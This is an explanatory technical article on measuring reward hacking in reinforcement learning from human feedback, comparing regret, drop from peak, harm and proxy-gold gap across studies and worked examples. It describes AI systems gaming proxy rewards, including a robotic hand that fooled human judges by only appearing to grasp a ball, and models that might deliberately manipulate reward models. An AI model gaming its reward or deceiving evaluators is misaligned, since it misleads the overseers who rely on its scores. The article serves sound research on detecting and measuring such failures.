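# Separating regret from harm when measuring reward hacking in experiments

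## What an overoptimization experiment measures

Reward hacking happens when an AI system earns a high score on the reward its developers gave it without doing well at what they wanted. It is a case of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Nobody can write a formula for "a helpful answer" from a language model, and paying people to grade every answer during training would cost far too much, so developers use a cheaper score that mostly agrees with human judgement. When this score is wrong, training pushes the model towards the error as strongly as it otherwise pushes towards real quality.

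In an overoptimization experiment, researchers optimize a model against an imperfect score and measure its quality with a second score, which they treat as the truth. They then report failure in different ways. Some report how far the true score fell from its peak. Others report the shortfall from the best possible model, whether the model ended up worse than it began, or the imperfect score minus the true one. Still others count exploits or ask a judge which of two answers is better. Each method compares the final model with something different, so the same run can look like a success in one paper and a failure in another.

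### Policies, rewards and the distance between policies

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the action is an answer, and the policy is the model itself, viewed as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The starting policy, also called the reference, base or initial policy, is the model before anyone optimizes it against the score in question. It can usually follow instructions already, because developers have trained it on example answers.

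The standard way to improve on it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* breaks into three steps. Developers train a language model that can respond to users, collect human preferences to train a reward model, and then optimize the language model against the reward model. A reward model is typically a language model with an added output that produces a single number. To provide its training data, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training then adjusts the reward model until the preferred answer tends to get the higher number. These comparisons only show differences between rewards, so adding 5 to all of a reward model's scores would fit them equally well. This matters when researchers subtract one reward model's score from another's.

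The reward model's score is the proxy reward, the imperfect score that training or selection optimizes. A proxy doesn't have to come from human preferences. Lambert describes RLHF as now only one part of the training that follows pretraining, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. A set of software tests is also a proxy, since code can pass the tests and still be wrong.

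The simplest way to optimize a proxy is best-of-n, which draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's weights. Reinforcement learning does change them, over hundreds or thousands of small steps. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Many developers also subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy drifts from the starting policy.

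KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures that drift. Take an answer from the optimized policy π, divide its probability under π by its probability under the starting policy π₀, take the natural logarithm, and average over many answers:

KL = average, over answers y drawn from π, of log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

KL divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a short technical explainer, treats it as the amount of optimization done. Suppose someone samples from the starting policy until an answer falls into some chosen set, and keeps that answer. The KL divergence is then minus the natural logarithm of the set's probability under the starting policy. For a set that the starting policy hits 1% of the time, that is about 4.6 nats.

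For best-of-n, many papers calculate the KL divergence from the starting model with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. It gives about 0.6 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000, so each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which the literature had treated as exact, is an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, so best-of-n fails only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the policy approaches always giving the good output. That policy's divergence from the starting model is log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close when every answer is improbable, as long texts are, and n is not too large. The correction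 can move a point along the horizontal axis of a best-of-n plot, but it doesn't change the reward at that point.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring what optimization does to true quality takes a great many human judgements, because the effects are small and plotting a whole curve requires measurements at many points. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoids this by replacing the human judges with an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. Its score, the gold reward, is defined as the true quality.

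The rest of the design copies ordinary RLHF, except that the gold model replaces the human annotators. The policy generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred. The experimenters collected 100,000 of these comparisons and held back a tenth for validation. They trained proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the remaining 90,000 comparisons or on smaller portions of them. They then optimized a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both reward models scored the resulting answers, but only the proxy influenced the policy.

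Gold reward is easy to track as optimization proceeds. For best-of-n, the experimenter generates one large pool of answers per prompt, scores it with both models, and averages over every possible subset of size n. This gives the expected gold reward for any n up to the size of the pool. Gao and colleagues went as far as n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the experimenter scores the policy's answers during training. Afterwards, Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averages 0, scaled the gold scores to unit variance, and recalibrated the proxies. A gold reward of 1.0 therefore means one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

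The typical result is what Goodhart's law predicts. As KL divergence grows, proxy reward keeps climbing, while gold reward rises, levels off and then falls. Simple formulas fit these curves. Overoptimization is the stretch where gold reward falls. Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise gold reward and to lower it, so Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

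Later papers have repeated the experiment with other models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt it from openly available components, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. In some runs they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time and a gold model's labels are unrealistically consistent. They say the gold model should be much larger than the proxy because human preferences are presumably too complex for any reward model to capture in full, and a small model imitating a large one has the same limitation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

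Gao and colleagues name the use of a gold model in place of people as the main limitation of their work. Their experiment captures the mismatch between a proxy and the labels it learned from, but not the mismatch between those labels and what people actually want. They cite an earlier project in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as though it was grasping a ball and fooled the human judges who supplied the labels. The synthetic design can't reveal this kind of failure because whatever the gold model prefers is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues add that their results might not carry over to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. If the proxy and the gold model share a blind spot, a policy can exploit it and both scores will go up.

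Later papers have tried to limit this problem. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) averages two gold models built on different model families and checks them against AI judges from a third family. The two gold models agreed with each other on 91% of a set of calibration pairs, and the two main judges agreed with the gold reward on 85% and 86%. This is reassuring, but each judge still disagreed with the gold reward on about one pair in seven, and AI judges may share errors with AI reward models. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) asks only that a study state what its independent evaluation measures and not treat it as an oracle. All the numbers below measure gold reward, so a flat gold curve does not rule out a decline that people would notice.

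### Where each measure starts counting

Suppose a run has finished and the experimenter has its gold curve. Each measure in this family compares the final gold reward with a different reference value.

Regret is the gold reward of the best policy minus that of the policy obtained. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define it this way for methods that choose among sampled answers, with a high-reward "comparator" policy in place of the best one. They also prove that when the reward model is imperfect, no algorithm can reduce regret below a certain level in the worst case. Some regret is therefore unavoidable, and a method could be at fault only for falling short of the attainable ceiling, which is the most gold reward that any method could reach with the same data and optimization budget. Theorists can bound this ceiling from quantities such as the number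 of comparisons and the KL divergence allowed.

The drop from peak is the highest gold reward reached during optimization minus the gold reward at its end. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal version, the "normalised drop height", for small artificial environments in which one can compute the best and worst policies exactly. They rescale rewards so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, which turns the drop into a fraction of the whole available range. (Their formula subtracts the peak from the end, so a fall comes out negative. The sign here is the other way round.)

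Harm is the amount by which final gold reward falls below that of the starting policy, or zero if it does not. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use the starting policy's reward as the threshold for reward hacking. They argue that a definition needs a threshold because we would not necessarily call a proxy hacked if optimizing it yielded mediocre answers that were not obviously bad, and that the performance of the model one already had is a natural choice.

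The proxy-gold gap is the proxy reward minus the gold reward for the same policy, with both on a common scale. It compares two scores of the final model rather than comparing that model with another. Gao and colleagues interpret the gap as the shortfall between predicted and actual reward, and therefore as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the proxy. The common scale matters because, as Wahi points out, the gap changes whenever the proxy's units or offset change. The order of subtraction also varies between papers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), subtracts the proxy from the true reward.

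In symbols, with the words standing for gold rewards except where marked:

- regret = best − end
- drop from peak = peak − end
- harm = start − end, or 0 if that is negative
- proxy-gold gap = final proxy reward − end

Of the first three, harm is never larger than the drop, and the drop is never larger than regret. This is because a run includes its own starting point, so its peak cannot be below its start, and no peak can be above the best policy. A run with harm must therefore also have a drop and regret, but regret does not imply a drop, and a drop does not imply harm. Most of the confusion in reading these experiments comes from assuming that they do. The gap is not part of this order.

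### Three invented runs

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Three runs start from the same policy, which has a gold reward of 0, and use the same data and budget. The best policy scores 2.0, and the attainable ceiling is 1.4. Run A's gold reward rises to 1.0 and then falls to 0.4. Run B's also rises to 1.0, but then falls below its starting level to −0.3. Run C's rises slowly to 0.3 and never falls. The final proxy rewards for A, B and C, on the same scale, are 1.2, 1.0 and 2.0.

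| Run | Peak gold | Final gold | Final proxy | Regret | Drop from peak | Harm | Proxy-gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 1.0 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |

Regret and drop from peak rank runs A and C in opposite orders. A has slightly lower regret, 1.6 against 1.7, but it lost more than half of its gain after peaking, while C did not drop at all. Harm doesn't distinguish A from C, because only run B left the model worse than it started. The proxy-gold gap nevertheless ranks C last, behind B.

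All of these rankings are arithmetically correct. The three runs share the same best policy, so regret ranks them only by final gold reward. Someone who has to deploy one of the final models should slightly prefer A, and has no reason to care that A was once better. Drop measures each run against its own peak, so a low drop is a good result only if the peak was high. A run that stayed at 0 throughout would score a perfect 0 on both drop and harm, but its regret would be 2.0.

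Real runs show the same kind of disagreement. Wang and colleagues report the gap ("rent") and the drop ("deadweight loss") separately for the same reinforcement learning runs, using terms borrowed from economics. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the increase in proxy reward had no matching increase in gold reward. Yet gold reward had mostly levelled off, with a drop of only 0.00 to 0.10 standard deviations. The share in the invented run C is more extreme, at 85%. A reader would conclude from the share alone that the proxy had failed badly, but might see little cause for concern in the drop alone. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty in their training, which limits how far a policy can drift.

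### The parts of regret

Regret is the widest of the measures, and it lumps together things that have little to do with one another. The attainable ceiling and the peak divide it into three:

regret = (best − ceiling) + (ceiling − peak) + (peak − end)

The ceiling and the peak are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel and the parts sum to best minus end. None of the parts can be negative, because the ceiling covers every method with the same data and budget, including the run's own.

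| Run | Best − ceiling | Ceiling − peak | Peak − end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.7 |

The gap of 0.6 between the best policy and the ceiling is unavoidable shortfall. It is the same for all three runs because they had the same data and budget, and only more or better data or a larger budget could reduce it. It makes up more than a third of run A's regret. Calling that portion damage from optimization would be wrong, because the starting policy, which had not been optimized against anything, has it too.

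The gap between the ceiling and the peak is the reward that some other method could have reached with the same resources but this one never did. The gap is 0.4 for run A and 1.1 for run C, which is most of C's regret. Nothing in C deteriorated. Its optimizer could have gained more reward from the same proxy, and stopping the run earlier would have made the result worse.

The last part, peak minus end, is the drop from peak, and it is the only part in which gold reward goes down. An experimenter who stopped runs A and B at their peaks would have avoided the whole drop, but outside an experiment there is no gold curve to show when the peak has come. Any harm is part of this drop. Run B lost 1.3 after its peak. The first 1.0 erased its earlier improvement, and the remaining 0.3 took the model below its starting point. Run A lost 0.6 after its peak but ended above its starting point.

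So runs A and C went wrong in almost opposite ways, even though their total regret was nearly equal. The three parts also differ in how easy they are to observe. An experimenter can read the fall from peak to end off the gold curve, but the other two parts require values for the best policy and the ceiling, which the experimenter has to estimate in a language-model experiment.

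## How far true reward falls from its peak

Of the three parts of regret, the drop from peak is closest to the usual picture of reward hacking. *Lecture 9*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, describes a recurring pattern in which training reward keeps climbing while downstream evaluations peak and then decline. The drop from peak measures the size of that decline.

Which method appears better can depend on whether policies are compared at their peak or at the end of training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter language models to write stories. Another model of the same size supplied the training signal by picking the better of two drafts. A larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, was the gold evaluator and rated each policy every ten steps on an Elo scale, like the one used in chess. One policy, whose judge had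 been specially trained for the task, peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. A second policy, whose judge had no such training, peaked lower but scored 542 at the same step. The specially trained judge therefore produced the better policy by peak score but the worse one by final score. The final gap of 41 points is slight, since on the usual Elo scale the second policy would win about 56% of comparisons with the first. The first policy's drop of 302 points is much larger, and means its best snapshot would beat its last one about 85% of the time.

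### Where the fitted curves turn

Gao and colleagues summarised their gold curves with two formulas. Writing d for the square root of KL divergence and R for gold reward, with the starting policy at 0:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α controls the early rise and β the later decline. The best-of-n curve is a parabola with slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, where gold reward is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum gold score.) Gold reward returns to its starting level when α − βd = 0, at d = α/β. This is twice the distance of the peak and, because KL divergence is d squared, four times the KL divergence.

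For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at the peak, when log d = α/β − 1. True reward returns to its starting level when log d = α/β. The two logarithms differ by 1, so between these points the distance d grows by a factor of e and the KL divergence by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

If x is the distance as a multiple of the peak's distance, the share of the peak gain that remains is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning. Neither ratio depends on α or β, so one table can show the drop for every curve of either kind.

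| KL divergence as a multiple of its value at the peak | Gain lost, best-of-n | Gain lost, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 17% | 8% |
| 3 | 54% | 22% |
| 4 | 100% | 39% |
| 7.4 | 295% | 100% |

True reward therefore starts falling long before there is any harm. A reinforcement learning run that reaches four times the KL divergence at the peak has lost 39% of its gain but still scores zero on harm. The curves are fairly flat around the peak, so exceeding the peak's KL divergence by half loses very little of the gain.

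The thresholds of 4 and 7.4 are extrapolated from fitted formulas, and the measurements cover only part of the range. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. But under this formula, an experiment that ends at 10 nats can include both the peak and the return to the start only if the peak comes by 2.5 nats, or about n = 32. If gold reward peaked at n = 1,000, the return would come near 24 nats, which would take about 50 billion answers per prompt to reach.

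The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. Gao and colleagues fitted it to the early part of each run and compared its predictions with the rest, but they had chosen the formula after seeing whole runs. It has an infinite slope at the origin, so they expect it to fail there. A variant with log(1 + d), which avoids this problem, extrapolated substantially worse. Gao and colleagues also warn that the trends may not hold once models are capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

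With a positive β, both formulas eventually fall below the starting level, regardless of what data beyond the measured range would have shown. A real run might level off instead, or a KL penalty might halt it, as early stopping would. The thresholds are useful for seeing how far apart degradation and harm can be, but they are poor forecasts of when a particular run will become harmful.

### A drop in one case out of five

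Karwowski and colleagues estimated how common such falls are using their normalised drop height, which is the drop as a fraction of the range between the worst and best policies.

The researchers used Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. Some were square grids, from 2 by 2 up to 14 by 14. Others were grids with a cliff that the agent might slip over, branching trees, or sets of up to 512 states with random connections. In each environment, they drew two random reward functions and called one of them the true reward. Mixing the two in different proportions gave ten proxies, some nearly identical to the true reward and some unrelated to it. For each proxy, they computed policies at 27 levels of optimization pressure, using two definitions of pressure, and recorded the true reward at every level.

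True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. This percentage depends on the mix of cases in the grid. In a separate set of runs, the drop tended to be larger for proxies further from the true reward (correlation 0.29), so a grid with more distant proxies would probably have shown more drops. The cases also overlap, since ten proxies share each environment. A tiny fall counts the same as a collapse in this percentage, and small drops were the most common, with sizes following a roughly exponential distribution.

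In the other 80.7%, true reward never fell. This group includes proxies that led to nearly the best policy and may also include proxies that barely improved true reward, because normalised drop height is zero for both.

### Why true reward turns down

Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting earlier steps more heavily than later ones. These frequencies serve as coordinates, so each policy is a point, and together the points fill a solid shape with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward depends only on how far along that direction its point lies.

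A two-dimensional example shows how true reward can fall while proxy reward rises. Suppose proxy reward increases fastest due east and true reward increases fastest at 60 degrees north of east. Someone walking east gains one unit of proxy reward and half a unit of true reward per step. Eventually they reach an edge of the shape and can gain more proxy reward only by following it. If the edge runs 60 degrees south of east, each further step gains half a unit of proxy reward and loses half a unit of true reward. If it runs 60 degrees north of east, each step gains half a unit of proxy reward and a full unit of true reward.

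The proxy is equally wrong in both cases, and only the wall differs. For true reward to fall, the angle between the two rewards must exceed the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the wall. With the southward wall, the two angles are 60 and 30 degrees. A proxy closer to the true reward makes the first angle smaller and a drop less likely. More optimization makes a drop more likely, because the second angle shrinks as the path meets more walls.

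It is less clear how much of this carries over to language models. In the comments on a blog post by Karwowski and colleagues, one reader objected that reinforcement learning on a language model is probably nothing like a direct climb through this shape. Another, John Wentworth, argued that real proxies fail because they stop resembling the goal at all outside familiar conditions, as when a bounty on dead snakes led people to farm snakes. One of the researchers replied that their angle measure treats all states and actions alike, while a real policy visits only a few of them. Two rewards can therefore seem close in everyday use but be far apart by this measure. The geometry explains the drops in the small environments well, but it is at best an analogy for language models.

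### Other ways to score the fall

Karwowski and colleagues also tried four alternatives to the height of the drop. All of them split the true-reward curve at its peak:

- Simple integration multiplies the area under the curve before the peak by the area after it.
- Weighted correlation-anticorrelation combines how consistently reward rises before the peak with how consistently it falls afterwards, and gives the most weight to peaks near the middle.
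- Regression angle fits a straight line to each side and multiplies the two angles.
- Relative weighted integration adds a second curve, showing the reward of a policy trained on the true reward at the same pressure. It multiplies the area between the two curves before the peak by the area between them after it.

The printed formulas seem to contain mistakes. The first, for example, gives a higher score when reward stays high after the peak, but it should give a lower one. Unlike the others, the fourth compares the run with what training on the true reward would have achieved, so it is closer to regret than to a drop from the peak.

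Karwowski and colleagues report that all five measures correlate highly, and they chose drop height because it is the simplest. But before computing the correlations, they kept only examples in which the drop occurred at an optimization pressure above 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, "to avoid selecting adversarial examples". This filter removes curves with early drops and curves with no drop. A measure related to regret would disagree most with drop height on the curves with no drop. The correlations therefore support using drop height to rank curves that rise and then fall, but they don't show that a run with a small drop came close to the best possible true reward.

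### Stopping before the fall

The drop is only part of the problem, and Karwowski and colleagues have solved that part for their environments with an early-stopping rule. The rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. It halts optimization once the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below the sine of that limit times the length of the proxy's reward vector. Past that point, at least one true reward allowed by the limit would decrease. They prove that the rule prevents any drop if the limit is correct. They also prove that, for optimizers whose gains diminish steadily, it picks the point on the path with the best worst case.

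In the two-dimensional example, the limit is 60 degrees, whose sine is about 0.87. Walking east gains 1 per step, which is above 0.87, so optimization continues. Walking along either wall gains only 0.5, so the rule stops optimization at the wall. Stopping avoids a drop in true reward at the southward wall but misses the most valuable part of the route at the northward one, and the two walls can't be told apart from the proxy reward.

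The experiment used the same environments as before. Early stopping reduced normalised drop height to zero in every case, but it also lost a good deal of true reward. The table lists these losses, as a range where the two definitions of optimization pressure gave different results.

| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss | Loss exceeded in a quarter of cases | Largest gain in any case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
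| Cliff | 44% | 42–44% | 71–72% | 14% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36–37% | 68–70% | 62% |
| Plain grid | 29–31% | 21–22% | 46–54% | 21% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% | 36–39% | 49% |
| Random connections | 10% | 0.1% | 14–15% | 43% |

Karwowski and colleagues never state what baseline they measured these losses against, but the fully optimized policy fits their results. Early stopping sometimes gained reward, which happens against that baseline whenever true reward would have fallen more than it rose over the rest of the run. That baseline also fits their remark that the method can yield less true reward than naive optimization. The baseline can't be the peak of the same run or the best policy, because a stopped policy can't score above either.

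On that reading, the high average losses are not surprising. In about four in five runs, true reward ended at its peak, so stopping early could only reduce it or leave it unchanged. Even in runs with a drop, stopping early often didn't help. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to the loss against the size of the drop. It crosses zero at a drop of about 0.21, so on average early stopping helped only when the run would otherwise have lost more than a fifth of the range between the worst and the best policy. The size of the drop explains only 23% of the variation in the loss.

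One reader of the blog post predicted that the rule would stop too early to be useful. Another replied that a limit on the angle excludes the worst reward functions, so the outcome need not be that bad. The results depend on the environment. With random connections, half of the runs lost almost nothing, while on the cliff a quarter lost more than 70%. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method when preventing a drop matters much more than good absolute performance. Outside an experiment, developers would also have to estimate the angle. An estimate that was too high would stop the run even earlier, and one that was too low would void the guarantee.

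This is the clearest case of a perfect score on drop alongside a large shortfall in reward. A paper that reported only normalised drop height would make the rule look like a complete success. Regret would show the shortfall, and so would a simple comparison of final rewards.

### Runs that never rise

Early stopping gets its perfect score by ending the run while true reward is still climbing. A run whose true reward stays at its starting level, like the flat run described earlier, gets the same score without a stopping rule.

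This can happen in theory even when the proxy score is very high. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a theoretical paper on RLHF, considers reward models whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. With such errors, some policies can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true utility than the base model. The paper doesn't predict that training will find these policies. But if a run went straight to one, its gold curve would be flat, and an experimenter looking for a drop would find nothing wrong.

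It is better to report the drop alongside the peak's height above the starting policy than to divide the drop by that height, because in a flat run both are zero and the ratio is undefined.

### Peaks that are only noise

The second weakness has the opposite effect and produces drops where there are none. In language-model experiments, each point on a gold curve is an average over a limited sample of answers, so it has some error. The highest of many such points is likely to have a positive error, whereas the final point is not selected for being high. Subtracting the final point from the maximum therefore gives a positive drop on average, even when the true curve is flat.

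Suppose a flat curve has k checkpoints with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. This bias then creates an average false drop equal to the expected maximum of the k errors, which is at most σ√(2 log k). The expected maximum is about 1.5σ for 10 checkpoints, 2.2σ for 47 (the usual number of snapshots per run in Raychev and colleagues' experiments), and 2.5σ for 100. Aouad and colleagues use the same kind of bound on how much reward a policy can gain by choosing among many answers with random quality.

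Suppose gold scores vary between answers with a standard deviation of 1, and the experimenter averages 400 answers at each checkpoint. Then σ is 0.05, and 47 checkpoints give a false drop of about 0.11. The largest drop that Wang and colleagues found in their reinforcement learning runs was slightly smaller, at 0.10 standard deviations. The bias can only inflate a drop, so accounting for it would strengthen their conclusion that gold reward had mostly levelled off. But it would seriously weaken any claim that a drop of that size is evidence of overoptimization.

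This bias is smaller in some experiments than in others. Karwowski and colleagues computed rewards directly from each environment's known rules, so they had no sampling error of this kind. Reusing the same prompts at every checkpoint partly correlates the errors, which reduces the bias. Experimenters usually compute best-of-n curves from one pool of answers for all values of n, which has a similar effect.

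Gold reward rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many questions, and it can be erratic for a single one. For one of Gao and colleagues' questions, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the chosen answer at n = 1 had a gold reward of −0.52. At n = 10 it was "A sponge", with 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it was an answer about a tornado, with −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it was an answer about a pothole, with 0.55. An experiment that stopped at n = 1,000 would show a drop of 0.82 for this question, but one that continued to n = 30,000 would show none.

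Held-out peak selection removes the bias that comes from sampling answers. The experimenter splits the evaluation prompts into two halves, uses the first to choose the peak checkpoint, and uses the second to measure the reward of that checkpoint and the final one. Errors in the second half don't affect the choice, so a flat curve gives a drop of zero on average, and individual results can be negative. The method sometimes selects a checkpoint that isn't the best, so it slightly underestimates a real drop on average. Since the ordinary method overestimates the drop, reporting both gives a rough range for the true value.

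New prompts cannot correct for luck in training, though. A policy may have been briefly better at step 200 for reasons that would not recur in another run, and it would still score higher on both halves of the prompts. To find out whether the method produces the peak consistently, the experimenter has to repeat training with different random seeds, choose the peak step from some of the runs and measure the drop in the others. Raychev and colleagues report the average of each run's five highest-rated snapshots alongside its peak, which reduces the effect of a single lucky snapshot. But they still select those five using the gold evaluator's ratings, and they compute the uncertainty intervals by resampling the comparisons between snapshots, so the intervals don't measure how much a second training run would differ.

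Averaging the curves from several seeds before looking for a peak also reduces noise, by half for four independent runs. But when the runs peak at different times, one run's rise offsets another's fall, and the average curve can look almost flat even though every run dropped substantially. Showing each run's drop alongside the averaged curve makes this visible.

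## How far the policy falls short of the best one, and how much of that is avoidable

Regret includes the shortfalls that the drop from peak leaves out, even those nobody could have prevented. Its size depends heavily on which policy the experimenter treats as best.

### Regret on a scale from zero to one

Regret is in units of gold reward, so a regret of 0.7 in one experiment may mean something quite different from 0.7 in another. Normalised regret removes the units by dividing by the range between the best and worst policies:

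normalised regret = (best − obtained) / (best − worst)

The best policy scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Theorists like this scale because it lets them state one result for every environment.

The problem with normalised regret is that it depends on the worst possible policy's score. Run A in the earlier invented example had a regret of 1.6. Its normalised regret is 0.4 if the worst policy scores −2 and 0.1 if the worst policy scores −14, although nothing about the run has changed. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that the worst policy represents a capable and malicious agent, which is not what most people fear from a slightly wrong reward. One can compute the worst policy exactly in a small environment, but nobody knows how bad a language model's worst possible answers are, so the ratio is of little use for language models.

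### Low error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses normalised regret to study rewards learned from data. Its main result is that a reward model can have a small training error and still lead to a policy with high regret.

No fixed level of average error in the reward model is low enough to be safe for every data distribution. Suppose a prompt has three kinds of answer: excellent ones with a gold reward of 1, ordinary ones with 0.5, and nonsense with 0. Nearly all the training answers are ordinary, and one in a thousand is nonsense. The reward model is exactly right except that it gives nonsense a score of 2. Its average error on the training distribution is 0.002. But a policy that maximizes this reward model always produces nonsense, so its normalised regret is 1, the worst possible. If one training answer in a million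 is nonsense instead, the average error falls to 0.000002 and the regret is still 1.

Once the distribution is fixed, a small enough average error does guarantee low regret. Suppose every possible answer has probability at least p in the training data, and the average absolute error is e. For the optimized policy to prefer a bad answer to the best one, the errors on those two answers must add up to at least the regret. Each answer contributes at least p times its error to the average, so regret can't exceed e/p. For a language model, though, p is the probability of the least likely text it might write, which is so close to zero that the bound is too large to be useful.

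This result shows that a low error doesn't guarantee a good policy, but it doesn't show that training will find the nonsense. A large regret also doesn't mean that optimization caused it, and, as Marklund and colleagues object, a policy well short of the best can still be beneficial.

### The regret of best-of-n

Huang and colleagues replace the least likely answer with a less extreme measure, the coverage coefficient C, which is large when the starting policy rarely gives the answers that the high-reward comparator policy would give. For example, C is 100 if the comparator gives only answers from a set that the starting policy hits 1% of the time, and gives them in the same relative proportions. The reward model's error, ε, is its root mean square error on answers from the starting policy.

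The lower bound applies to every method that samples from the starting policy and uses only the proxy's scores. For any such method, regret is at least √C × ε / 4 in at least one case. With C = 100, rewards between 0 and 1, and an error ε of 0.1, the bound is 0.25.

A reward model can be accurate on average but uninformative about the rare answers that matter. Suppose two groups of answers each make up 1% of the starting policy's output. One group has a gold reward of 1, and all other answers have 0. The reward model gives both groups 0.5 and scores the rest correctly, so its root mean square error is only about 0.07. No method can tell from these scores which group has the gold reward of 1, so any method will have a regret of at least 0.5 in one of the two possible cases. Yet picking between the groups at random raises the average gold reward from 0.01 to 0.5, so a policy can have this much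 regret and still be much better than the starting policy.

Best-of-n can do worse than this limit. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues' bound on its regret, for rewards between 0 and 1, is

C/n + √n × ε

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because best-of-n can make any single answer up to n times as probable as before, which can multiply the mean square error by n. The two terms balance when n is (C/ε)^(2/3). For C = 100 and ε = 0.01, that means n ≈ 460 and a bound of about 0.43, while by the same rough calculation the limit for the best method is 0.10. Huang and colleagues prove that the difference is real in the worst case. As the reward model improves, the unavoidable regret shrinks in proportion to ε, but the regret of best-of-n may shrink only in proportion to ε^(2/3), even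 with the best choice of n.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the limit up to a constant factor. It sets a threshold on proxy reward and discards every answer below it. Above the threshold, it accepts an answer with probability proportional to the margin, so a very high score makes acceptance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A separate parameter controls how cautious the method is, so drawing more samples doesn't make it less cautious. Choosing the ideal value of this parameter requires knowing C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know.

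Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), exam questions in mathematics and chemistry (MMLU), and harder mathematics (MATH). They drew 20,000 answers per question from the language model Phi-3-Mini and used four reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the starting policy, with best-of-n first and the pessimistic method second.

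| Task | OASST, 1.4B | Gemma, 2B | Llama, 3B | Armo, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −5.6 / 0.9 | 4.1 / 5.6 | 12.1 / 12.0 | 13.1 / 12.4 |
| MMLU | −5.6 / −0.7 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 16.2 / 21.1 |
| MATH | 3.3 / 3.4 | 15.4 / 18.4 | 41.7 / 41.5 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

The comparison favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues picked its best setting but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Even so, many of the differences are within the margins of error, which are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points elsewhere. The clearest gain is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n made the policy worse than it began. Huang and colleagues think the results are close because answers in these tasks are either right or wrong. Under their theory, well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal for such tasks.

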